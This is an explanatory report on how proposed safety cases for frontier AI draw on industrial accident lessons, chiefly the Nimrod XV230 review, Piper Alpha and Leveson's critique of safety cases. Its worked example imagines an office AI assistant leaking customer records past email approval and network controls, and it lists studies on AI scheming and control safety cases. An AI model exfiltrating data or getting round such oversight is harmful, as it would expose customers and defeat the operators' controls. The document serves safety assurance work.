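# How frontier AI safety case proposals use lessons from industrial accidents

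## Safety cases and their adoption for frontier AI

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must submit one to their regulator, and the Ministry of Defence requires one for the equipment it buys. Since 2024, researchers, AI companies and a British government institute have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The method has failed before, most notably in the loss of the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 in 2006, and those who adopt it for AI can learn from such accidents.

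Most authors start from the wording of a 2007 Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) drops those three adjectives and divides the rest of the definition into four parts. The scope specifies the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments explain why the evidence shows that the system meets the objectives, and the evidence consists of test results, expert judgements and records.

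Buhl and colleagues also sketch how the parts might look for a large language model. The scope covers a model open to anyone with a free online account, with a margin for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around it. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must write a new case. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event killing at least a thousand people below one in ten million per year. The central argument is that the model lacks the capability to cause such harm, which is known as an inability argument. For evidence, the developer would offer capability tests, a record of how experts chose the danger thresholds, and a report from outside red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be good enough, even for the models of 2024.

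A safety case differs from a collection of test results in two ways. First, the reader starts by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Second, the case makes a claim about an outcome, so even a developer who ran the best tests available must still explain why the results mean that the risk is low enough. Usually the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator then decides.

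### One example in two notations

Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, breaks a top-level safety claim into subclaims, argument strategies and evidence. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the safety consultancy Adelard, links each claim to its evidence through a stated argument.

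Suppose a company wants to use an AI model, M, as an assistant inside its office network, but worries that M will leak customer records. It knows of two ways out of the network: email and direct connections to outside machines. Its safety case might contain three claims.

| Statement | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| M, used inside the office network, will not leak customer records | Goal G1 (rectangle) | Claim 1 |
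| Argue over each way out of the network | Strategy S1 (parallelogram) | Argument |
| Email and direct connections are the only ways out | Assumption A1 (oval marked "A") | Contextual note on Claim 1 |
| M cannot send an email without a person's approval | Goal G2 | Claim 2 |
| M cannot open a connection to an outside machine | Goal G3 | Claim 3 |
| Report of the email-approval test | Solution Sn1 (circle) | Evidence for Claim 2 |
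| Report of the network penetration test | Solution Sn2 | Evidence for Claim 3 |

In the GSN drawing, solid arrows run from G1 through S1 to G2 and G3, and from each of those to its test report. By drawing them the author asserts that G2 and G3 together are enough to establish G1. A hollow arrow joins S1 to A1. An assumption, under SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), is a statement that the author intentionally leaves unsubstantiated. (SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association whose members maintain the notation.)

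The case has at least two flaws. The person who approves M's emails may not read them, in which case G2 can be true while records still leave. And if the office has a shared folder that copies itself to a contractor's computer, A1 is false. The case could fail even if both test reports were flawless, because these flaws are in the steps between the statements. Since 2021, the GSN standard has allowed such an objection to be drawn as a goal or a piece of evidence that points at whatever it challenges. This kind of objection is called a defeater, a recorded reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. SCSC also cautions that using the notation does not establish the truth of the argument.

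The CAE version has the same content but uses fewer kinds of box. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* allows the argument box to be left out where the approach is straightforward or the audience knows it well. In this example, that would remove the line "argue over each way out of the network", which is the line most likely to make a reader ask whether there are other ways out. CAE also uses "argument" to mean the single step that joins a claim to its support, whereas Buhl and colleagues follow the GSN usage, where it means the whole hierarchy of claims.

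### Why regulators gave up fixed design rules

Operators once demonstrated safety by meeting technical requirements that the regulator had written. A series of accidents discredited this approach, because an operator could satisfy every rule without working through the hazards of its own plant. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the change industry by industry. The Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to nuclear licensing in Britain, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety case requirement to 1965. The 1976 chemical accident at Seveso in Italy brought legislation on major industrial hazards. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, objected that the existing rules imposed solutions instead of objectives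 and had fallen behind the technology. He also warned that compliance could take precedence over wider safety (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). He wanted regulations that mainly set goals, although the government told the House of Commons that it expected some detailed rules to stay (Hansard, 1990). Offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992 and put some of his principal recommendations into law, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) by HSE, the British safety regulator.

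Britain's 1994 railway safety case regulations were partly a response to the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988, but they were also meant to help oversee a network that privatisation was splitting among many companies. According to Sujan and colleagues, Cullen saw the safety case mainly as a way for operators to assure themselves that they had looked systematically for danger, with regulatory approval as a secondary function.

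### The AI documents

Proposals for frontier AI arrived quickly once they began. The main documents, with the dates of their first release, are:

- 2023: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company-wide safety policy and a forerunner of the proposals.
- March 2024: *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, working independently.
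- October 2024: *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research organisation.
- October 2024: a summary of Assurance 2.0, a stricter general method for building and challenging such cases, by Rushby (2024) of the research institute SRI with Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London.
- 2024: *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, by Roger Grosse at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. ASL-4 is a level on the company's own scale of model risk.
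- November 2024: *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, by Mikita Balesni, Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues, from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.
- November 2024: *Safety case template for frontier AI: A cyber inability argument*, by Arthur Goemans, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body named above.
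- January 2025: *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Tomek Korbak, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, from the Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.
- March 2025: *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the Institute.
- March 2025: *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Ibrahim Habli, Richard Hawkins and colleagues, from the University of York.
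- May 2025: *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues at the Institute.
- May 2025: *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum and colleagues, some independent and some at the Institute.
- 2026: *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins and colleagues at York, a critique of most of the AI work above.

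Unlike the rest, the OpenAI document is a safety framework, a policy for all of a company's models that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds and lists the precautions that each threshold triggers. A safety case concerns one system, and Buhl and colleagues argue that it must also justify the thresholds, so showing that a developer followed its own framework is not enough. Anthropic and Google DeepMind later wrote safety cases into their frameworks. When Feakins and colleagues surveyed the AI safety case literature, none of the work they listed had gone through formal peer review.

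### The inference beneath the proposals

Feakins and colleagues summarize the reasoning behind these documents in one argument. Safety-critical industries use safety cases and offer techniques that people can carry over to frontier AI, so developers should use safety cases for frontier AI. They add that if AI researchers carry over none of the relevant techniques, the premise about techniques doesn't support the conclusion, and what developers call a safety case is only evidence presented at release. Their more detailed criticism is that much of the AI work comes close to this.

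The wide use of safety cases is evidence that industries accept them, but of little more. Clymer and colleagues introduced the safety case as a method used in six British industries, a number they took from Sujan and colleagues. That review covered only sectors and standards in which safety cases already played an important part, so it could not show how industries fare without them. It was also a rapid review, which specialists in each industry carried out over three months in 2011. It reported that no industry had adopted safety cases because of empirical evidence that they work. Industries adopted them because it seemed obviously better to write the reasoning down than to leave it implicit. Aircraft certification does not require a safety case, yet aviation has extremely low accident rates. None of this shows that the method is useless, and a study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand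 found that the sector still regarded it as the most effective approach available.

The York reconstruction leaves out part of Buhl and colleagues' argument. They concede that there is little empirical evidence for safety cases, and they offer a second argument that does not depend on the record of other industries. They argue that safety cases do better than fixed rules where nobody yet knows which rules to write, where companies know far more than their regulator, and where the few companies concerned can afford the cost. They think frontier AI fits that description. Their argument is close to Cullen's complaint about offshore rules, and I find no reason in the York paper to reject it.

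This argument supports using safety cases rather than rules, but a developer can still write a bad safety case. To prevent that, frontier AI proposals need the lessons other industries learned when their own safety cases failed.

### A test for borrowed lessons

This report classifies each accident lesson in a proposal by what would change if the lesson were removed. If every recommendation would stay the same, the lesson is *cited only*. If the lesson affects who writes, reviews or updates the safety case, it is a *process change*. If it affects the claims, subclaims or evidence inside the safety case, it is an *argument change*. Lessons in the same proposal can have different labels, and a single lesson can produce both kinds of change.

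The office assistant M can illustrate all three. One lesson is that people who write safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, meaning they tend to seek and accept evidence for their existing belief that the system is safe.

- Cited only: a proposal describes an air accident, warns against confirmation bias, and then asks M's developers for exactly the safety case in the table above.
- Process change: a proposal requires engineers from outside the company to review the case, with the power to keep M off the network. The diagram itself stays the same.
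- Argument change: a proposal forbids authors to assume that their list of dangers is complete. Assumption A1 must become a fourth claim with its own evidence, such as the report of a search for other ways out of the network.

Outside reviewers might also find the shared folder and force the same correction. The change to the argument makes the gap visible to every reader, including those who would not have looked for it.

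The test can miss a lesson that a proposal uses without citing its source. Engineers put much of what they learn from accidents into standards and guidance, and later authors follow these without knowing or naming their origin. The GSN standard, for instance, calls it essential good practice to examine an argument critically "to remove potential bias". An AI proposal that adopts GSN and follows this advice gains some protection against confirmation bias, even if it cites no accident. The Nimrod review may have influenced the advice, since it came out in 2009 and SCSC's contributors wrote the first version of the standard between 2007 and 2011, but the dates alone don't establish that it did. A fair reading of any proposal therefore has to include the standards it relies on.

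The opposite error is to assume that an accident influenced a safety practice because a document cites it. A company might hire outside reviewers because its financial auditors already work that way, and add a reference to the Nimrod accident afterwards, which would make the practice look like a lesson from the accident. The link is stronger when authors give the accident as their reason for a recommendation. If they mention both without connecting them, readers can conclude only that the recommendation agrees with the lesson.

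## The Nimrod review's findings and recommendations

The Nimrod MR2 was an RAF maritime reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Secretary of State for Defence asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, was published on 28 October 2009. Chapters 9 to 11 cover the Nimrod's safety case, and Chapter 22 covers military safety cases in general. Most published guides to safety cases now refer to the review, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which the Military Aviation Authority, Britain's military air regulator, wrote for people who have to produce them.

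### From the refuelling to the explosion

XV230 was flying a routine mission over Helmand province in support of NATO and Afghan troops. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, describes its last minutes. The aircraft refuelled in the air from a Tristar tanker. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew received two warnings almost at once, of fire in the bomb bay and of smoke or hydraulic mist in the elevator bay. Within a minute the aircraft lost cabin pressure, and within two the camera operator reported flames behind the starboard engines. The pilots sent a Mayday and turned for Kandahar. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw XV230 explode at about 3,000 feet. The crew had followed their emergency drills, but they could not reach the fire, which was in a part of the lower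 fuselage with no automatic fire suppression.

This space, the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, contained a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). Haddon-Cave put the temperature of the pipes at 400 degrees. Fuel entered the bay, touched an exposed part of the duct and ignited.

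The source of the fuel is less certain. The RAF's Board of Inquiry, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, thought it had most probably escaped during refuelling. But the Military Aviation Authority reports that the Board gave equal weight to two sources, an overflow through a tank's blow-off valve during refuelling and a leak from a coupling between fuel pipes. Haddon-Cave, who had further evidence, judged the overflow more likely.

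The difference affects what a safety case would have had to look for. A leaking coupling is a broken part, but the blow-off valve and the hot duct both worked as designed, and the danger came from placing the valve just forward of the duct. If Haddon-Cave was right about the fuel, XV230 may have burned without any component failing, and engineers who asked only how each part might break would have missed the hazard. In later speeches he called the accident "a pure technical failure", which obscures this point.

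Haddon-Cave traced the causes over more than three decades. From the 1960s onwards, designers placed hot pipes where fuel could reach them. The fleet leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people came to regard the leaks as normal. From the late 1990s the RAF flew its ageing Nimrods harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while repeatedly postponing their retirement. During the same years the Ministry of Defence cut budgets and reorganised after the 1998 defence review. Chapter 13 of the review, hosted by the RAF veterans' association UKMAMS OBA as *XV230 Chapter 13*, concludes that safety and airworthiness were no longer the top priority just when the old aircraft needed more care.

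The safety case came near the end of this history, so it did not create the hazard. Haddon-Cave criticised it so severely because he considered it the best opportunity to find the hazard before anyone died.

### A safety case that missed the fire

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, but work on the Nimrod's had already begun. According to the review, in a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave's speeches instead place the outsourcing in 2004 and 2005. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, with the defence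 technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave described the Nimrod safety case as "entirely outsourced". That is too strong, because the ministry took part in the third phase, but the manufacturer did most of the analysis he criticised.

The summary is also the best source for the share of hazards left unresolved: BAE Systems had left 40% "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Engineers track hazards in a hazard log, a running record of each identified hazard, the measures against it, and whether it is still open. The two percentages describe different gaps in the work and may overlap, so they can't simply be added. Haddon-Cave says the hazard that destroyed XV230 was among the 40% left open.

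An accurate hazard log for an old aircraft will include some open hazards, which the operator can use to decide where to spend money next. But officials were wrong to accept the Nimrod safety case as complete with so many still open. They signed it off during a slide presentation. None of the aircrew or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped to write it, and very few knew that it existed.

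The case also contained plain factual errors. The Military Aviation Authority compares the case with the real aircraft and attributes several of the errors to a lack of input from operators or maintainers, or to neglect of service records. The table's last column is based on the Authority's reasoning, which this report extends to the remaining rows.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft | Where the correction could have come from |
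|---|---|---|
| The bay had fire detection and suppression | It had neither | An inspection of the bay |
| The hot duct was in use only during engine start | It was in routine use throughout flight, to supply an extra air-conditioning system | Aircrew |
| The duct had insulation that kept its surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others | Maintainers |
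| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | There were 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 | Maintainers and leak records |
| No mention of the danger from the blow-off valve just forward of the bay | Fuel had escaped from this valve during earlier refuellings, and fuel running back along the fuselage could get inside | Records of earlier incidents |

Haddon-Cave said in 2017 that the case failed to address the absence of fire suppression. The regulator's version is more serious, because a safeguard that exists only on paper discourages readers from thinking further about the fire. Army Technology reported that the head of the ministry's project team, who had worked on the hazard analysis with BAE Systems, said they had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable".

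The table also shows what the same safety case left out about a hazard it listed. Its writers knew that a fire in the bay was possible, but not how the fuel would get there, how often the duct was hot, or that nothing in the bay would put the fire out.

Haddon-Cave attributed all this to a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that treated the safety case as a record of something they already knew and filled it in accordingly, which is a simple form of confirmation bias. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because thirty years of service can reveal frequent faults but is much less informative about a rare combination of events. Over those years the RAF had also added air-to-air refuelling equipment and started to use its aircraft more heavily.

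The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but that did not prevent any of this. The Military Aviation Authority lists the failure of independent scrutiny among the causes, alongside the poor analysis. Appointing an outside reviewer therefore could not have been enough on its own.

The review concluded that XV230 would not have been lost if the safety case had been done with proper skill and care. This assumes that a careful team would have found the danger and that the ministry would have acted on the finding. At least the first assumption is hard to dispute, because the errors in the table were so basic and the information needed to correct them was readily available.

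### Twelve shortcomings of military safety cases

Haddon-Cave did not think the Nimrod safety case was exceptional. Chapter 22 lists twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general, which concern their authorship, content, audit and upkeep. He repeated the full list in 2017.

Four of the twelve criticisms concern who writes the safety case and why. Project teams routinely outsourced the work to consultants who knew little about operating or maintaining the equipment and might never have seen it. Operators and maintainers, who knew the most, had little or no input. The cost of the cases was out of proportion to the risks. Many cases existed only to comply with a rule, so they followed one repetitive format and gave the answer that the customer or designer wanted. Secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some of them.

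The largest group, with six, concerns content:

- The documents were too long and repetitive, often to justify an invoice.
- Their language was obscure.
- They gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones.
- For older equipment, they were often little more than a search through design papers from decades before.
- They described that equipment as designed, ignoring wear and deterioration.
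- They argued that a platform was safe and did not examine why hazards might make it unsafe, which made them self-fulfilling prophecies.

The review's only criticism of audits is that auditors checked the process used to produce a safety case and paid little attention to its substance. Such an auditor could confirm that the Nimrod team had held its meetings and completed its forms, but never ask whether the dry bay had a fire extinguisher.

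The last shortcoming was that safety cases were not maintained once written, and were often out of reach of the front-line staff who might have used them. The Nimrod case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

Haddon-Cave called the overall result "paper safety", meaning documents that describe a system as safe without making it safer. He thought military safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people false confidence.

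Haddon-Cave described the twelve faults with words such as "often", "routinely" and "tend" and gave no figures, so his list cannot show how common each fault was. It has some independent support, since he pointed out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard several of the same complaints years earlier. The faults are not equally serious. A long, obscure and expensive safety case can still be correct. The self-fulfilling prophecy comes closest to explaining the Nimrod errors, because people who expect to conclude that an aircraft is safe have little reason to check the bay.

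### The Risk Case

Despite these criticisms, Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, on condition that it slimmed the documents down and brought the work in-house (Recommendation 22.1). Each platform would have a single, concise, through-life case, meaning one that its owner maintains from design to retirement. The regulator would own the case, and a single risk register would support it.

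Recommendation 22.2 was to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to "focus attention on the fact that they are about managing risk, not assuming safety". (The 2024 AI framework by Clymer and colleagues uses "risk case" in a different sense.) Under Recommendation 22.3, the regulator and the armed services would write and maintain Risk Cases themselves, and would take back any that industry was managing. Recommendation 22.4 was to give front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing and maintaining them.

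Recommendation 22.5 was to redraft the ministry's rules around six principles, whose initials spell SHAPED. A Risk Case should be:

- Succinct
- Home-grown
- Accessible
- Proportionate
- Easy to understand
- Document-lite

By the test set out earlier, nearly all of these are process changes. They alter who writes the case, who owns it, how long it is and who can read it. None of the six principles requires an author to look for reasons why the system might be unsafe. They could still improve the argument indirectly, since someone from Kinloss would have known that the hot duct ran throughout the flight, and would have been more likely to notice the mistake in ten pages than in a thousand. But people with operating experience can also believe their aircraft is safe when it isn't, and a short document can still contain false statements.

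Having the regulator own the Risk Case also creates a difficulty, because a regulator that writes a safety case is badly placed to reject it. In a 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave listed independence among the four principles he considered most important, and argued that the people who set safety policy, regulate and audit must be thoroughly independent. He was less absolute about outsourcing, saying that companies that had to outsource should keep enough expertise of their own to understand what they were buying, and should not outsource their thinking.

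### Arguing that "the risks are controlled"

John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two academics at the University of York, proposed changing what a safety case argues. Haddon-Cave shared their concerns and reported them in Chapter 22. Because no system is absolutely safe and military equipment normally enters service with limitations, they said a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should identify where further work is needed to reach an acceptable level of safety.

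The new wording changes how readers treat open hazards. If the top claim is that the Nimrod is safe, a reader who already believes this can see the 40% of hazards still open as paperwork to finish later. If the claim is that the Nimrod's risks are controlled, each open hazard contradicts it, because nobody has yet shown that risk to be under control. The writers must then close the hazard, restrict how the RAF flies the aircraft, or state openly that the claim does not yet hold.

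However, the new wording would not have exposed every error. The safety case recorded that a suppression system controlled the risk of fire in the dry bay. A writer who believed that would have made the same mistake with either wording of the claim, and only a check of the aircraft would have corrected it. The advice on wording needs to be combined with the involvement of operators and maintainers, as in Recommendation 22.4.

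McDermid and Kelly considered it counterproductive, for old equipment, to reconstruct the safety case that should have been written when the system was new. In their view, safety case authors should list the hazards, their causes and the existing controls, and then decide where the controls are inadequate. They should begin with operations, where the risks arise, and ask what information the people managing those risks need. The purpose is to help someone decide which risks to accept and where to spend money on reducing them, starting with the most significant. Senior managers also need this information in a form they can use.

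In the Nimrod safety case, BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence set out to show that an aircraft already in service was safe. If they had instead been deciding whether to stop using the hot duct, or to stop refuelling in the air until someone had dealt with the overflow, they would have had to ask what could go wrong in the bay, and the document would have been very different.

### Haddon-Cave's warnings about GSN

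Haddon-Cave's list of shortcomings mentions consultants' outsized GSN charts. He returned to the subject in 2017 with two warnings.

Haddon-Cave's first criticism was that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Its author writes the desired conclusion at the top, as goal G1, and then looks for support, so the conclusion may end up determining the logic. Haddon-Cave loosely called this fault-tree analysis, which is a different technique in which engineers assume that something has gone wrong and work back to its possible causes. He wanted safety engineers to make a habit of starting from that assumption.

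The warning applies to any argument written from the conclusion downwards, including one in plain prose, so it isn't a reason to avoid GSN in particular. Drawing defeaters on the diagram can help, but only if somebody looks for them.

Haddon-Cave also warned about complexity. He had seen GSN drawings that were yards long, and thought their size gave people false comfort. He cited Ibrahim Habli and Kelly, who wrote of an "illusion of truth" in graphical arguments, and he recommended an article by Kelly on seven common traps for safety case authors. Their criticism carries some weight because it came from York, where GSN began.

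In the same speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and said that they were here to stay. He thought they gave people a structure for analysing, anticipating and reducing risks when used properly, but became a comfort blanket when used badly, and that in some fields they had become part of the problem. The review therefore gives little support for abandoning safety cases or for treating having one as proof of safety.

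### What the Ministry of Defence did with the recommendation

The ministry replied to the review on 16 December 2009. In a statement headed *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations and named a new approach to safety cases among its plans. In his speech to the House of Commons, the Defence Secretary instead prioritised a new military aviation authority, changes in the management of airworthiness, and the ministry's relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

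The regulator's manual is better evidence of what happened than the acceptance of the recommendation. The manual's third issue, which cites documents from as late as 2018, shows that the ministry kept the method but did not adopt the recommended name.

| Recommendation | Military Aviation Authority's manual |
|---|---|
| 22.1: keep the concept, with one through-life case for each platform, owned by the regulator | The concept and the through-life case remain, but the operator owns the case once the aircraft is in service |
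| 22.2: rename it the Risk Case | The name is "Air System Safety Case" |
| 22.3: the regulator and the services write it, not industry | The official responsible for buying the aircraft starts the case and the operator takes it over; contractors own the cases for aircraft that they operate |
| 22.4: a major role for front-line operators and maintainers | Operators must have enough influence over the intended use, the hazards and the argument |
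| 22.5: rules based on the SHAPED principles | Reports should be clear and concise, and the manual reprints the twelve shortcomings as a warning |

In the armed forces, the owner of a case in service is a "duty holder", a named person in the chain of command who is accountable for risk to life. Haddon-Cave had wanted this individual accountability, and he welcomed the duty holders in his 2009 statement. The Military Aviation Authority says it keeps itself separate because, if the regulator prepared the safety argument, the same people would be writing it and declaring it acceptable. The ministry was right to depart from the review on this point, and its approach followed Haddon-Cave's principle of independence more closely than his own recommendation did.

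The old wording also survived in the top-level claim of an Air System Safety Case, which is that the aircraft is "safe to operate" and is being "operated safely". To support this claim, the owner has to show that the risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and the manual treats hazard management as critical. Much of McDermid and Kelly's thinking is therefore present, but not in the top-level claim. Other Ministry of Defence safety guidance also still uses the term "Safety Case", and defends it partly on the ground that written records help a department with high staff turnover.

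It is hard to say how much the name matters, because an author can assume safety in a document called a Risk Case and look hard for danger in one called a safety case. The regulator has reported a more worrying problem. Its auditors found that people did not properly understand how to develop and use a robust safety case. Too often, the case was just a store of evidence that was not clearly connected to the claim of safety. The regulator compared this with the warehouses of impenetrable paper that Haddon-Cave had described. After these findings, it commissioned a study by Niteworks, a partnership of the ministry, industry and academics, which reported in October 2016.

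Niteworks recommended that the regulations should define a safety case based on an explicit argument, tied to the aircraft's intended use and maintained throughout its life. The regulator accepted the recommendations and added them to its rules and manual where it thought appropriate. By then, seven years had passed since the review appeared, and the ministry had long since created a new regulator and new duty holders.

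## Leveson's critique, its critics and other industrial accidents

Haddon-Cave blamed the people who wrote and accepted the Nimrod safety case for its failings and recommended keeping the method. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, thought the method was partly at fault. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defined a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. The paper drew attention in the United States, where people were debating whether to adopt safety cases for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout.

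Peter Wilkinson replied to Leveson in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011, revised 2014), a review with the same title as her paper. He had worked on Britain's offshore safety case regime at HSE, had been the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator, and was under contract to advise the US Chemical Safety Board on Deepwater Horizon. He therefore knew these regimes well and had some reason to defend them.

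### Confirmation bias

Leveson's best-known objection is that people are prone to confirmation bias, and a safety case requires its author to argue that a system is safe while letting the author choose the evidence. She concludes that authors will miss dangers and that their safety cases will inspire more confidence than they deserve. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that this and her other criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's.

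The presumption that a system is unsafe does not fully guard against this, because only the reader of a safety case starts from it. The author usually works for the developer and starts by believing that the system is safe.

Leveson defended the objection in a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, agreed that the bias was real but thought it affected every kind of regulation, since developers always select the facts they show a regulator. Leveson answered that engineers who must follow a set process don't select evidence, so the bias does not arise. Her answer works for choosing tests but not for interpreting the results. A rule can require a team to inspect every fuel coupling, but the team still decides whether a damp patch counts as a leak. Chambers similarly said that beautiful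 paperwork from a review often has no bearing on whether the review was effective.

In a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one participant objected that "confirmation bias" originally meant something narrower, in which a person acts on a belief, experiences the world as if it were true, and so comes to believe it more. That may be right, but it doesn't make the errors in the Nimrod safety case any less serious.

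The objection about confirmation bias still stands. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. Wilkinson accepts the problem and says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously. It is still unclear whether an explicit argument makes the bias worse, a question Andrew Rae (2014) of the University of York identified when he summed up the mailing-list dispute. Writing the argument down may commit its author to the conclusion, but it also lets a critic see which step to question.

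### What accident records can show

Leveson also argued that nobody had shown safety cases to work. Few researchers had studied the question rigorously. Some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates", she wrote, while the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, had an excellent record without them. If she was right, regulators had no good reason to prefer safety cases to their existing rules.

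Wilkinson replied that Leveson gave no source for the offshore claim and that North Sea data did not support it. However, the data he pointed to begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regulations took effect, so they can't show what the regulations changed. He was more convincing about submarines. Fixed rules are much easier to write for them than for offshore installations, because the US Navy runs a few classes of similar boats, whereas many companies run installations that differ in design, equipment and risk.

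Leveson later weakened her comparison. When a British engineer cited his country's good safety record, she replied that it was "dicey at best" to link national accident rates to a way of regulating, and that Britain's lead in safety began at least a century before safety cases. Her reasoning also applies to offshore oil and to SUBSAFE, which she cited again in the same message.

Wilkinson conceded Leveson's remaining complaint, that the evidence is thin. Major accidents are rare and have many influences, and ordinary workplace injuries, though common enough to count, do not track the risk of an explosion. But he regretted that she made so little use of a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. The review found good support for the view that safety case regulations improve how companies identify and control hazards, sometimes because companies were examining their operations systematically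 for the first time. It also found mixed views about safety culture and disputes about cost. The review's title refers to "perceived" benefits, and it is better evidence of what people in the industry thought than of accidents avoided.

### Research on effectiveness

The evidence had not improved much a decade later. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little research on whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. All three work at the University of York, where Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began, so they had no obvious motive to understate the evidence.

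They single out a 2017 study by Rinehart and co-authors as the main work on the subject. It extracted seven claims that supporters make for assurance cases, the broader family to which safety cases belong:

- They succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice.
- They organise information more effectively.
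- They address modern certification problems.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They give a practical, robust way to establish due diligence.

Several of these could be true of a system that later kills people. A company can get certified efficiently and establish due diligence with a safety case that misses the fatal hazard. The study's evidence was also indirect, coming from published literature and from interviews in which practitioners described their own work.

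Experiments would be better but are hard to run. The researcher Graydon later proposed hypotheses of the form "this kind of argument gives this person more of this benefit than that alternative". Habli and colleagues object that such hypotheses leave out the type of system and the setting, and no company is likely to pay to assure the same system twice for a comparison. They want researchers to study how safety cases change what engineers do. Safety cases may help because engineers come to understand a system better while writing the argument by hand. If so, software that writes the argument for them could remove the benefit.

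They also reject the idea that safety cases might have no effect, because a safety case at least costs money that could have paid for other safety work. Safety cases should be compared with the alternatives, most of which also lack good evidence. Leveson's objection is therefore a sound reason to doubt strong claims for safety cases, but it doesn't support fixed rules. Faced with a similar lack of evidence, Sujan and colleagues suggested that hospitals might best use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that safety is acceptable.

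### Probabilities for rare events

Safety cases often accompany goal-based regulation, and some of the goals are numerical. Leveson (2014) reproduced the part of her paper that describes such targets. One example requires that the chance of a piece of aircraft equipment giving undetected false information about the quality of its own data be below one in a thousand per flight hour.

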